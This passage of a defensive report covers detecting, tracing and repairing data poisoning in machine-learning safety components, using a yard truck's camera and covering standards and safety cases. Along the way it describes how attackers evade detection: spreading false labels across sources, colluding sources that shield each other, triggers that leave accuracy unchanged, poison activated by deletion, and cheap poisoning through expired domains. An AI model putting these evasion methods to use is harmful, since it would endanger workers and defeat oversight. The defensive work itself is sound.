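The developers have to group the data by the right entry in the provenance record. Suppose one annotator has falsified 250 labels on images from all 20 cameras. Each camera has 12 or 13 of these labels, so leaving out any one camera still leaves about 237 in the training data. Leaving out the annotator's data removes all 250. Testing both the cameras and the 20 annotators takes about 40 retrainings. An intruder who can write to the label database could spread the false labels evenly over cameras and annotators, and then neither grouping would isolate them.

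Two dishonest sources can also protect each other. In an example from the follow-up, device A sends 40 false points at x = 5 and device B sends 40 at x = 2.5. Removing A moves the boundary back towards the correct place, so B's points count as errors and accuracy drops from 89% to 78%. This makes A look honest. By placing its points differently, B can make an honest device look poisoned. The method can still catch B in both cases, because B's points look like ordinary poison. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore suggest that whenever developers find a bad source, they recheck the sources they have already judged. For 20 cameras, this could take a few hundred retrainings.

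The trusted test set also needs reliable labels. If a dishonest annotator labelled it, a model that has learned the annotator's errors scores well, and removing an honest source may appear to improve the component.

Baracaldo and colleagues designed their method against attackers who want to reduce accuracy. A backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy, like the one in *BadDreamer*, passes the test because removing it doesn't raise accuracy.

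An honest source can fail the test if nobody else covers the same conditions. Suppose camera 7 faces the low sun and supplied all 40 images of crouching workers on wet ground in that light. In the version of the test without trusted data, the developers leave camera 7's images out of the evaluation, so no test image shows those conditions and the test can't measure the benefit of covering them. If the camera's unusual lighting makes the component slightly worse on the other cameras' images, the developers will reject their only source of images for a dangerous case. They should inspect a source that fails the test before they remove it.

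### Tracing one failure to its training images

Suppose a truck in service fails to detect a crouching worker, and a colleague presses the emergency stop in time. The developers now have an input that produces the dangerous output, which they lacked before the component entered service. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts from a single failure of this kind and searches for the training data responsible.

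Their method first estimates how the network's internal numbers would change if it had learned nothing from a given training image. It sorts the images into two clusters by these changes. It then adjusts a copy of the network until the copy gives no definite answer for one cluster but keeps its answers for the rest. Next, it gives the copy the input that the original network got wrong. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster didn't cause the failure and the method sets it aside. It splits the remaining images again and continues until it can't rule out any more.

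In one test with a trigger, the original network's average loss for the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a confidence of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 (98% confidence) after the network unlearned an innocent cluster, but rose to 6.91 (0.1% confidence) after it unlearned a poisoned one.

Across nine combinations of attack and data set, at least 98.4% of the images the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned images. The attacks included *Witches' Brew*, for which outlier removal had found poisoned images only slightly more often than chance. The poisoned images that the method missed seem to have the least effect. In one attack, leaving them out of the training data lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned images chosen at random. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours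 on one machine.

But the trigger attacks on images poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than 250 images in 100,000. The method also needs the exact input that failed, so the truck has to save its camera frames whenever somebody overrides it.

The same procedure can help to tell poisoning from other causes. If unlearning either cluster disturbs the wrong answer, Shan and colleagues conclude that no particular group of training images caused it. They tested the procedure on evasion attacks and ordinary mistakes, and it never classified one as poisoning. A batch of accidental labelling errors might well look like poisoning, though, because they also push the network towards the same wrong answer. This makes little difference to the repair, since the developers have to correct the labels in either case.

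Tracing can work for other kinds of model if the developers have kept the necessary records. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), tracing methods for federated learning typically assume that someone stored information about each participant's updates during training. Developers of code-completion models don't keep such information, so these methods can't be used on those models.

### From images to a source

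The developers look up each suspicious image in the provenance record to find out who or what made it suspicious. Suppose the trace returns 245 images. If the annotators had labelled equal shares, each would have labelled about 12 of these images. If annotator 12 labelled 240 of them, the developers check that annotator's work next. If the images are spread over all the annotators but went through the same version of the cropping software, the fault more likely arose in that software. If the labels no longer match the ones the annotators signed, someone or something changed them later.

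None of this proves intent. Annotator 12 may have misread the instructions, or somebody else may have used the account. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could stage a failure so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. They want trustworthy provenance records and human confirmation before anyone assigns blame.

Developers can also follow the record in the other direction, from a bad source to everything that depends on it. Once they have identified annotator 12, they can list every data set that contains this person's labels and every version of the component trained on those labels. If one of those versions labelled new images for its successor, the new labels are suspect as well. The developers should mark all of this data as withdrawn but keep a copy, because they may need it as evidence.

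### Going back to an earlier version

The quickest response is often to reinstall an older version of the component, but this helps only if that version is older than the bad data. *Federated Unlearning Framework for Digital Twin–Based Aviation Health Monitoring* simulates a fleet in which one aircraft's pressure sensors drifted from round 21, so the last version without drifted data was from round 20. Going back to round 49, just before the system flagged the aircraft, would have achieved little.

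Returning to an older version also brings back its faults. Suppose the yard's last clean version often misses visitors in dark coats. The company might run it only in areas closed to visitors until the repair is ready. If every version the company has kept was trained on the bad labels, the company should stop the trucks.

### Retraining

The most thorough repair is to retrain the component from scratch without the bad data. This removes the data's influence completely, but only if the developers have found all of it.

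In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only part of the bad data is removed before retraining. They altered 1% of the training data and found that removing 80% of the altered data and retraining was not enough to undo the damage. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 100 of the 500 altered images stayed in the training set. The result fits the finding that a backdoor may need only a certain number of poisoned records, in which case removing most of them doesn't help if enough remain.

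With provenance records, the developers can avoid this problem by withdrawing a whole source instead of only the images they have identified. If all the false labels came from annotator 12, withdrawing that person's 5,000 labels also removes the false ones that the trace missed. The images themselves are sound, so the developers can have someone else relabel them. Keeping the images preserves coverage of crouching workers, who probably appear in about 100 of them.

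If a faulty camera produced bad images, new labels won't help. The developers can use the maintenance log to find when the lens was dirty and withdraw only the images from that period. Kabashkin's repair of the drifting aircraft likewise removed the updates from rounds 21 to 49 and kept the earlier ones. He warns that discarding everything from one participant can lose useful knowledge or make the model unstable, especially when there are few participants.

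### Removing influence without full retraining

Retraining a very large model can cost too much, so researchers have developed methods, called machine unlearning, that change the finished model instead. These methods were first developed mostly to honour people's requests to delete their personal data.

In Kabashkin's results, recall for hydraulic faults rose from 78.3% to 89.6% after the drifting aircraft's updates were removed, which is close to the 91.1% measured before the drift. The remaining gap may be partly due to the other aircraft, which from round 22 on computed their updates from a shared model that already contained some of the drift. Recalculating the average without the faulty aircraft doesn't change those updates.

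In a larger experiment in the same study, six of 30 participants sent corrupted data, including drifting readings and flipped labels.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| No corrupted data | 92.8% | 9.6% |
| Corrupted data, no treatment | 84.1% | 24.5% |
| Filtering of unusual updates during training (the better of two methods) | 88.7% | 17.9% |
| Recalculating the model without the six participants' updates | 90.7% | 12.4% |
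| Further training with clean participants only | 92.5% | 9.8% |

The last two treatments require knowing exactly which six participants sent bad data. Recalculation also requires every participant's past updates, which take up a lot of storage in a large fleet. All the results come from a simulation, and there are few other results to compare them with. Of the 27 studies of embedded systems that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed, only three, including this one, deal with the integrity of training data or model updates.

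Tests against deliberate poisoning have gone much worse. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples. None removed the effects of every type of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that success varied widely with the attack and its settings, even though the developers in its scenario already knew which data were poisoned.

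Pawelczyk's team also devised a test for traces that don't show up in accuracy. They add random noise to some training images and keep a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they measure how the model's loss responds to small changes in the clean originals of those images. If this response still correlates with the stored noise, unlearning did not fully remove the images' influence on the model. The yard's developers could use the test on their component, but they would have to add the noise before training.

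Some methods are meant to work when developers have found only part of the poisoned data. One, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the model parameters that matter most to the known bad examples. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, it removed a backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, but noticeably reduced overall accuracy. It failed completely when some labels had been swapped between two classes. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Even the smaller loss could hide a serious drop in accuracy for a rare group, such as crouching workers.

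For a component as small as the yard truck's, full retraining is the better choice because it is practical and the evidence for it is much stronger than for unlearning. Unlearning might serve as a stopgap for a model that takes months to train, provided the system has other protection in the meantime.

### Testing before return to service

A repaired component has new internal numbers, so its old test results no longer apply. The developers need to repeat the whole acceptance test, with separate results for rare groups, because the repair may have damaged something unrelated to the fault. Removing data can even activate an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes poison that has little effect until the attacker gets some of the other planted data removed.

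The developers should check the test data for the same fault before they run the tests. If annotator 12 also labelled 5% of the test images and marked the crouching workers in them as "no person", about ten of the 200 test images of crouching workers have wrong labels. A component that detects all 200 workers would then score only 95% on that group, while one that had learned the annotator's error could score higher. The same problem occurred in the example with the two boundaries, where the better model looked worse.

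Developers can test the repaired component by replaying the frames from the incident, but they should keep those frames out of the training data, because the component could pass by memorising them. They should also record new scenes with crouching workers. To show with 95% confidence that the component misses a worker in fewer than 1% of such scenes, they need about 300 separate scenes without a miss. If they know or suspect a trigger, they should test with it in view, at different distances and in different light.

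If a runtime monitor learned what is normal from the withdrawn data, it also needs retraining and testing. Otherwise, it may accept the old fault as normal or flag correct readings, like the pressure monitor that engineers calibrated with a faulty sensor.

Finally, the developers have to fix whatever let the bad data in. For example, they may need to clean a dirty lens, rewrite a misunderstood instruction or replace a stolen password. They should also note in the provenance record that the data was withdrawn and why, so that nobody later restores it from a backup and trains the next version on it.

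## What do standards, regulators and security agencies require of the data?

The yard's developers are mostly following advice rather than legal requirements if they check where their images came from, withdraw a dishonest annotator's labels and repeat the acceptance tests. As of early December 2026, the most specific legal rules on training data are in the European Union's AI Act, and they will not apply to safety-related systems before December 2027.

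### What binds and what advises

A safety standard such as IEC 61508 contains strict requirements, but a company has to meet them only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, or if the company claims to conform. In Britain, according to the IET, the authorities expect a company to demonstrate that its system is safe, normally by following standards or other recognised good practice. The IET adds that there is no generally agreed good practice for AI yet. Developers also build learned components by methods very different from those in the conventional standards, so the company has to use other arguments to show that its system is safe.

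The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the software part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and has a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that term covers conventional programs that engineers configure with tables of data, so the annex may offer little on training data.

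The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals directly with AI in functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The certification company Nemko notes in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that a technical report gives guidance and has no mandatory requirements. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include mandatory requirements in Part 1. Its scope includes the effect of security threats on safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 3, a set of examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

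ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) explains how ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, applies to AI systems. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published in 2024 and 2025, covers machine learning in general and sets out measures of data quality and rules for managing it.

The main security document is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends ten practices and discusses three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. In 2025, the US standards institute NIST also revised its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which sorts attacks by the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge, and gives developers a shared vocabulary. In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA and partners in other countries issued principles for AI in industrial control.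 The agencies advise plant operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for AI failures, and warn against leaving safety decisions to language models.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current, third edition close to publication | Binds by contract, regulation or claim of conformity |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Advises |
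| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | No published version found, Part 3 in draft in April 2026 | Will contain voluntary requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Voluntary requirements |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published in 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary |
| *AI Data Security*, NIST taxonomy, industrial control principles | Published in 2025 | Advise |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Will bind |

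### Where the AI Act applies

Article 10 of the AI Act covers data, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The truck's camera component meets both descriptions.

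The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The date for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, is 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there.

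Since the amendment, Articles 10 and 15 no longer apply directly to machinery, which in EU law probably includes a truck that never leaves the freight yard. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The regulation applies from January 2027 and, even without the added requirements, obliges manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption.

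The AI Act applies even less directly to aviation than to machinery. The amendment added the same paragraph to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law, requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules about AI safety components under those articles. For machinery, the Commission must ensure by a deadline that its rules "reflect" those requirements. The aviation paragraphs set no deadline, and the existing aviation authorities remain in charge of approval. An aircraft maker therefore has no duty under Article 10 itself and must meet its requirements only as far as aviation rules adopt them.

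The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already given applicants more specific advice in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It advised them to define the conditions in which the component will operate, derive data requirements from those conditions, and then verify that the data are complete and representative for them. The test data have to be independent of the training data. In November 2025, EASA began a consultation on formal guidance along these lines. For an aircraft's landing camera, developers would have to list runway types, weather and sun angles before collecting images, rather than just describe the images they already had.

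### Eight demands

The next table compares the documents' requirements and recommendations for developers. The AI Act's requirements will be binding for the systems it covers, while the other two columns list recommendations.

| Demand | AI Act | Safety guidance | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements derived from hazards | Purpose, assumptions and gaps (Article 10) | Hazards determine what to collect | Sensitivity determines protection |
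| Representativeness | Sufficient for the intended purpose (Article 10) | All foreseeable conditions | Representative data, edge cases |
| Label control | Suitable labelling and cleaning practices (Article 10) | Awareness of errors in manual labels | Signed revisions, checked metadata |
| Independent test data | Same quality criteria as for training data (Article 10) | Separate data, possibly separate teams | No overlap, removal of near-duplicates |
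| Integrity protection | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate (Article 15) | Control of every change to data | Hashes, signatures, access controls |
| Provenance | Origin and collection of the data (Article 10) | Traceability to safety functions | Signed record that nobody can edit |
| Monitoring | Control of feedback loops (Article 15) | Checks for drift | Checks of inputs and outputs |
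| Re-verification after change | New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | New tests and an updated safety case | Verification whenever new data enter |

### Hazards or sensitivity

The IET advises developers to start from hazards and possible accidents and derive their data requirements from those, and warns them against writing the specification around data they already have. In the yard, the hazard is a truck hitting a person. That person may be standing, crouching or lying down, in any light and on any ground the yard has, so the developers need enough images of each combination. If they had started from their 100,000 images, they might have specified a component for "workers as they usually appear" and not noticed that only 40 images show a crouching worker on wet ground in low sun.

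Collecting more data in service doesn't automatically correct this. TR 5469 warns that a model which keeps learning from common cases can drift away from rare but real behaviour. Article 10 starts from the system's intended purpose and requires developers to state what they assume the data represent, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify gaps and ways to close them.

The NSA and its partners recommend sorting data by sensitivity and by how much protection it needs. A company that takes sensitivity to mean secrecy could set the wrong priorities for a safety-related system. The yard's pictures of workers are personal data and would go into a protected class. The label file holds little more than image numbers and the words "person" and "no person", so it might end up on an ordinary shared drive. But changing that file is the easiest way to make the truck dangerous, so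 a hazard analysis would put it in the highest class for integrity, whatever its class for secrecy.

Encryption, privacy techniques and secure deletion mainly protect secrets, while hashes and signatures protect integrity. Of the ten practices, only the one on reliable sources substantially addresses whether the data were originally accurate. A company could therefore follow most of the list carefully and still train a model on wrong labels.

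### How many errors are acceptable?

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". In its summary above the legal text, the Commission leaves out "to the best extent possible" and says that data sets must be free of errors. The summary isn't binding, and nobody could comply with it literally, since even widely used test sets have wrong labels in about 3% of cases. But the binding text contains no number, so the yard's developers can't tell from it whether a 1% rate of wrong labels on crouching workers is acceptable.

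Technical standards could fill in such details. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

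Article 10 requires developers to manage annotation and labelling, but it doesn't say how many people should label each image. The IET suggests using simulation to avoid errors by human annotators, because the program that draws a worker already has the worker's position. It adds that the simulation still limits how representative the data are.

The two traditions give complementary advice on test data. The IET suggests separate teams for development and testing, with the degree of independence linked to how much risk the system has to reduce. The third edition of IEC 61508 likewise introduces requirements on levels of independence for the people who carry out safety assurance. The NSA advises keeping the data sets free of overlap and searching for near-duplicates. The yard needs both independent testing and separate data, because a separate testing team can still receive frames from the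 same 100 incidents, and a developer who knows the test images can tune the component to them even if no frame appears in both sets.

### Security measures that can weaken the data

Some of the agencies' advice needs care in a safety-related system because the recommendations can conflict. The agencies recommend anomaly detection to remove suspicious data before training, and regular filtering to reduce the influence of outliers. They also ask developers to deal with edge cases, the unusual situations in which a model may malfunction, but outlier filters can remove rare dangerous scenes along with poisoned data.

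Data masking raises a similar problem. The agencies suggest replacing sensitive details with realistic substitutes that keep the overall distribution of values. If the yard instead blurs every worker's face, the blur appears in training images only where a person does, and the component may learn to look for blurred patches. In service, it could then miss workers because their faces are not blurred. The developers can avoid this by testing on unmasked images, if the privacy team allows it.

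Differential privacy, another suggested technique, adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. The agencies acknowledge that it can reduce accuracy. The loss is likely to be greatest for rare groups, because a group with only 40 images already has little influence on the model, and the method limits the influence of each image.

The agencies also propose adding clean data so that it "outnumbers" the poisoned samples and the model forgets them, if there are only a few. This may work against false labels that compete with correct ones. It is a doubtful defence against backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found, after the agencies had published their guidance, that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the amount of clean text. Extra images of crouching workers would still improve the yard's coverage, but the developers shouldn't count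 them as protection against a trigger.

### Who vouches for the data

The agencies give the most detail on data from outside sources. Some image collections are lists of web addresses, and the agencies estimate that an attacker can often poison one by buying enough expired domains for about 1,000 dollars, or 60 dollars in one case. They ask the makers of such lists to publish a hash of every picture, and users to discard any picture that doesn't match its hash. Sites such as Wikipedia publish copies of their pages at known times. For text from these sites, the agencies suggest copying the pages in a random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them.

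Inside the company, they recommend a signed database that lets people add entries but not change old ones. When an engineer permanently crops an image, the new version becomes a separate entry with a note of the change. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the developers should abort the run and audit the whole database.

A buyer should also consider asking suppliers for a formal certificate that their data and models are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate has limited value because a supplier who never looked for poisoned data can sign it truthfully. The agencies concede that filtering very large collections is a "best-effort endeavor" and that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods. They ask model suppliers for evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would be more informative to the buyer than the certificate.

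The AI Act will give some buyers a legal basis for requesting information from suppliers. As amended, it requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. The duty doesn't cover people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A medical company that downloads a small open vision model therefore can't use this rule to get the model's training history, and has to examine the model or choose another.

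### Telling drift from an attack

The IET and the security agencies both ask for monitoring in service. The IET wants developers to watch for drift and to build in correction factors where they can foresee it. The agencies also want operators to distinguish drift from poisoning. Their rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attacker.

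In safety-related systems, the speed of a change is a weak guide to its cause. The agencies' own examples of drift include a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which changes every value at once without any attacker. An attacker who spoofs satellite navigation can shift the position by a few centimetres at a time, and a backdoor may change nothing measurable until its trigger appears. If the yard's operators relied on speed, they might search for an intruder after a software update and recalibrate a sensor during an attack. Speed can help them decide what to check first, but they need maintenance records and access logs to find the cause.

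### The same label under two kinds of rule

Suppose an inspector finds a crouching worker labelled "no person". The safety standards treat this wrong label as a systematic fault. The team looks for the cause, perhaps an unclear instruction, corrects it and checks the result. The effort required depends on the function's integrity level.

A security team would ask who could have changed the label, what else that person could reach, and whether they still have access. It would save the logs before anyone corrected the file. It would also expect the attacker to adapt to its response, which is why the agencies recommend repeated risk assessments. Their guidance has no equivalent of integrity levels, and the same ten practices apply to an office chatbot and an emergency valve.

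The IEC keeps safety and security in separate documents. Apart from the hazard and risk analysis, IEC 61508 refers readers to the IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 27000 series for security, and to a technical report, IEC TR 63069, for coordinating security with safety. For specific security measures, the IEC's standard for machine control systems, IEC 62061, refers to IEC TR 63074 (IEC, 2021). This separation lets specialists update security advice without reopening a safety standard, but the safety and security teams can each satisfy their own documents while assuming that the other is checking the label file.

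Article 15 of the AI Act covers both errors and attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resilient to unauthorised third parties who try to alter their behaviour. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and evasion. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that both requirements demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and they identify shortcomings in the provisions. The wording on third parties may not cover insiders, since an annotator with permission to edit labels is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. But the article's list of attacks includes manipulation of the training data without specifying who does it, so developers would be unwise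 to exclude annotators from their measures.

### When a fix is urgent

The security and safety traditions conflict most after somebody finds an attack. Security teams want to close the weakness at once because an attacker may use it soon, but safety engineers want to verify the changed component before it returns to service, in case the change introduced a new danger.

The NSA guidance tells operators to update their models regularly with current data, and says that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model. The IET is stricter about the order and requires a company to test the retrained model and update the safety case before the system returns to service.

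Suppose the yard finds that an intruder has planted a backdoor in the truck's component. Removing the poisoned images and retraining takes two days. The developers then have to repeat the acceptance test, including about 300 new scenes with crouching workers, which take 15 working days if the crew can stage 20 a day. Skipping the test would be risky, because crouching workers are such a small group that a quick check of overall accuracy could miss a serious loss of accuracy in detecting them.

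In conventional software, an engineer can often reduce retesting with an impact analysis, which shows what parts of a program a change can affect. If a patch touches only the module that writes log files, the braking code may need few new tests. Retraining, however, can change every parameter in a neural network. TR 5469 lists the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verification. Because of this problem, developers can't limit their tests to the behaviour they meant to repair.

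The yard can act on the security problem without waiting for the new component. On the first day, it can withdraw the intruder's access, replace stolen keys and stop new recordings from entering the training set, none of which changes the component. Changes to software on the truck need more care, since even a new message check could delay the camera frames, but an impact analysis can cover these changes.

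The old component still has its backdoor for the next 15 working days. If anyone can trigger it by wearing a particular jacket, the company should stop the trucks or keep people out of their area. The IET recommends limiting what a learned component can do through physical guards, interlocks or a separate mechanism that keeps its output within safe bounds. If a bumper switch and a low speed limit already prevent serious injury, the trucks might instead continue at walking pace during the tests. The company has to verify this restricted mode before an emergency, including whether the bumper reaches a crouching worker.

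Routine retraining makes the same problem permanent. A yard that retrains every month would spend about 15 of the 21 working days in each month on the test of crouching workers alone. It could test less often by retraining only when monitoring shows a need, or test faster by staging scenes in several yards at once. If it does neither, it faces the danger TR 5469 describes, that continuous improvement gradually moves the component's behaviour away from what engineers tested.

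Since a change in US law in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and what their effects could be. It can then make those changes without waiting for the review of a new application, but it still has to run the tests. A scanner company could, for example, get advance approval to retrain on images from new hospitals. The approval covers only the changes described in the plan, so a company that wants to use it after a poisoning attack has to include the removal of bad data and the retraining in the original plan.

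The AI Act may give manufacturers a reason to delay repairs. Apart from systems meant for public authorities, high-risk systems on the market before the rules apply will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. That provision doesn't mention retraining. A manufacturer who is unsure whether removing poisoned data and retraining would count as a significant change might put off the repair, even though it would make the device safer.

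## How can a safety case justify relying on the data?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Following the conventional standards isn't enough to show that a learned component is acceptably safe, so part of the argument has to be about the data.

### From a hazard to a claim about data

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network for safety engineers, publishes a method for building such an argument for any kind of data, from railway signal layouts to training images. The latest edition is version 4.0 of SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026). Anyone who claims to conform to it must now analyse what malicious data could make the system do, and must keep the analysis valid through every later change. The process itself remains "substantially the same" as in version 3.7, published by SCSC (2025), which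 is the source of the ratings below. It has four phases:

1. Establish the context. The yard's safety team describes the truck and lists the items of data that matter, such as the label file and the live camera frames.
2. Identify the risks. For each item, the team goes through a list of properties (24 in version 4.0), such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness, and asks what happens if the data lose each one wholly or partly. If the label file loses accuracy for crouching workers, the truck may not stop for one.
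3. Analyse the risks. The team rates severity and likelihood and combines them into a data safety assurance level (DSAL) from 0 to 4.
4. Evaluate and treat the risks. The team accepts each risk, avoids it, transfers it or chooses treatments that match its level, and then rates what is left.

Risks in the second phase are easy to miss. SCSC describes a 2020 exercise in which a team considered how its system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if the system kept rejecting data for a long time. The yard's team would likewise have to consider what happens if a lens stays dirty all afternoon and the system keeps rejecting its images.

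Likelihood in this method is a judgement rather than a frequency. The team rates how directly a data failure leads to an accident, how much the system depends on the data, and how hard errors are to prevent, detect and correct. Each rating is high, medium or low, and the team uses the lowest valid one as the likelihood. For an accident that could kill one person, a high likelihood gives DSAL 4, medium gives DSAL 3 and low gives DSAL 2.

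Taking the lowest answer means that one good defence can lower the level, as long as it is in place. This makes sense for accidents but can set the level too low for attacks. Suppose the yard's team rates detection as "low" because many people check the images. The level then drops to DSAL 2, where SCSC no longer recommends a check by a separate person or system. Yet professional annotators missed most of the correctly labelled poisoned images in the experiment that Han and colleagues cite. The team should therefore count a defence against attacks only if it works against someone trying to get round it.

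The detailed treatment tables also leave out machine learning data. SCSC lists it as one of 25 categories of safety-related data, but the tables in version 3.7 cover only five of them. SCSC invites users to extend the tables, and the yard could reasonably borrow three treatments from other categories: hashes and signatures, which SCSC highly recommends for live data from DSAL 3; comparison with physical measurements, also highly recommended from DSAL 3; and the separate check, highly recommended at DSAL 4.

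### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, which Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, present as a journal article. In its data stage, developers turn the component's safety requirements into four kinds of data requirement. For the truck, these might be:

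| Kind | Example for the truck |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image comes from a camera at the height and angle used on the truck |
| Completeness | The images show each posture in each kind of light and on each kind of ground |
| Accuracy | The box around a half-hidden worker covers the visible part only |
| Balance | Crouching workers appear often enough for the component to learn them |

The developers justify these requirements in writing, collect the data, log their decisions and check the data against the requirements. They need separate datasets for development, for their own tests and for verification. The people who collect the verification data try to make the component fail with difficult but realistic scenes, and they keep those scenes secret so that the developers can't tune the component to them.

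In an AMLAS argument, the verification results are the direct evidence that the component meets its safety requirements. The argument about the data gives a reason to trust that evidence. Doubts about the data can therefore weaken the case for a component even if it passes verification, and good data can't make up for a failure.

None of the four kinds of requirement covers deliberate changes to the data, and a log of the developers' decisions doesn't show whether somebody edited the files afterwards. A safety case for the truck needs separate claims about tampering.

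### An argument for the yard truck

BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an assurance argument for an object detector in a road vehicle. For the freight yard, the top claim, supported by five others, could be that the truck stops before it injures a person in its way, in all conditions in which the company lets it drive.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
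|---|---|---|
| The data cover crouching workers | Number of separate incidents for each combination of conditions, results on verification scenes | A condition nobody listed, such as a worker under a tarpaulin |
| The labels are right | Second labelling, staged scenes in which the crew knows where everyone was | A mistake that both annotators make |
| Nothing changed after collection | Signed hashes from the camera to the training program | A stolen key, or a change before the first signature |
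| The sources were honest | Access records, secret double labelling, two signatures on each version | Two people acting together, or poisoned images with correct labels |
| Something else catches a failure of the component | Tests of the bumper switch and speed limit with the component turned off | A cause that disables both |

The doubt about coverage comes from the number of possible combinations of conditions. Three postures, three kinds of light and two kinds of ground give 18 combinations. Four kinds of clothing and three distances raise this to 216. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 scenes per combination, or 64,800 scenes, and a crew that stages 20 a day would need 3,240 working days. Testing every pair of conditions instead would take far fewer scenes, but it might miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as a crouching worker, wet ground and low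 sun. SCSC notes that it is hard to quantify when data are sufficient. The company can also narrow the top claim and keep the trucks parked when the ground is wet and the sun is low.

To find crouching workers whom the first annotator overlooked, the team has to check the images labelled "no person". The more obvious check, having two more people review the images labelled as showing a crouching worker, would miss them. Suppose 68,000 images are labelled "no person". A random sample of 300 without an error supports an error rate below 1%, which still allows for almost 680 overlooked workers. To show with 95% confidence that there are fewer than 20, the team has to check about 9,500 randomly chosen images and find no errors. At 200 images an hour, this takes one person 48 hours, which is reasonable for a safety-related system.

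People who check labels can make the same mistakes as the first annotator, especially when a crouching figure looks like a pile of sacks. How they settle disagreements also matters. Krause and colleagues found that the measured errors of a model for eye scans fell by 30% when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote.

Using a model to check the labels has a similar weakness. In interviews with Gopinath and colleagues, an engineer described training a first model, running it over all the data and relabelling the sequences with unusually high loss. This finds mistakes on a scale that people can't match, but the model learned from labels of the same kind, so it may miss the same errors. Staged scenes are better evidence because the crew knows where the worker was before anyone labels the image.

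Of the five claims, the claim that nothing changed has the strongest evidence, since a hash detects any later change. The remaining doubts are whether the data was altered before it was first signed and who holds the keys. SCSC's tables include a treatment that helps with the keys, which is to compare each new version of the data with the previous one and with the supplier's list of changes. If somebody with a valid key has altered 250 labels, the comparison shows 250 changes that are missing from the supplier's list.

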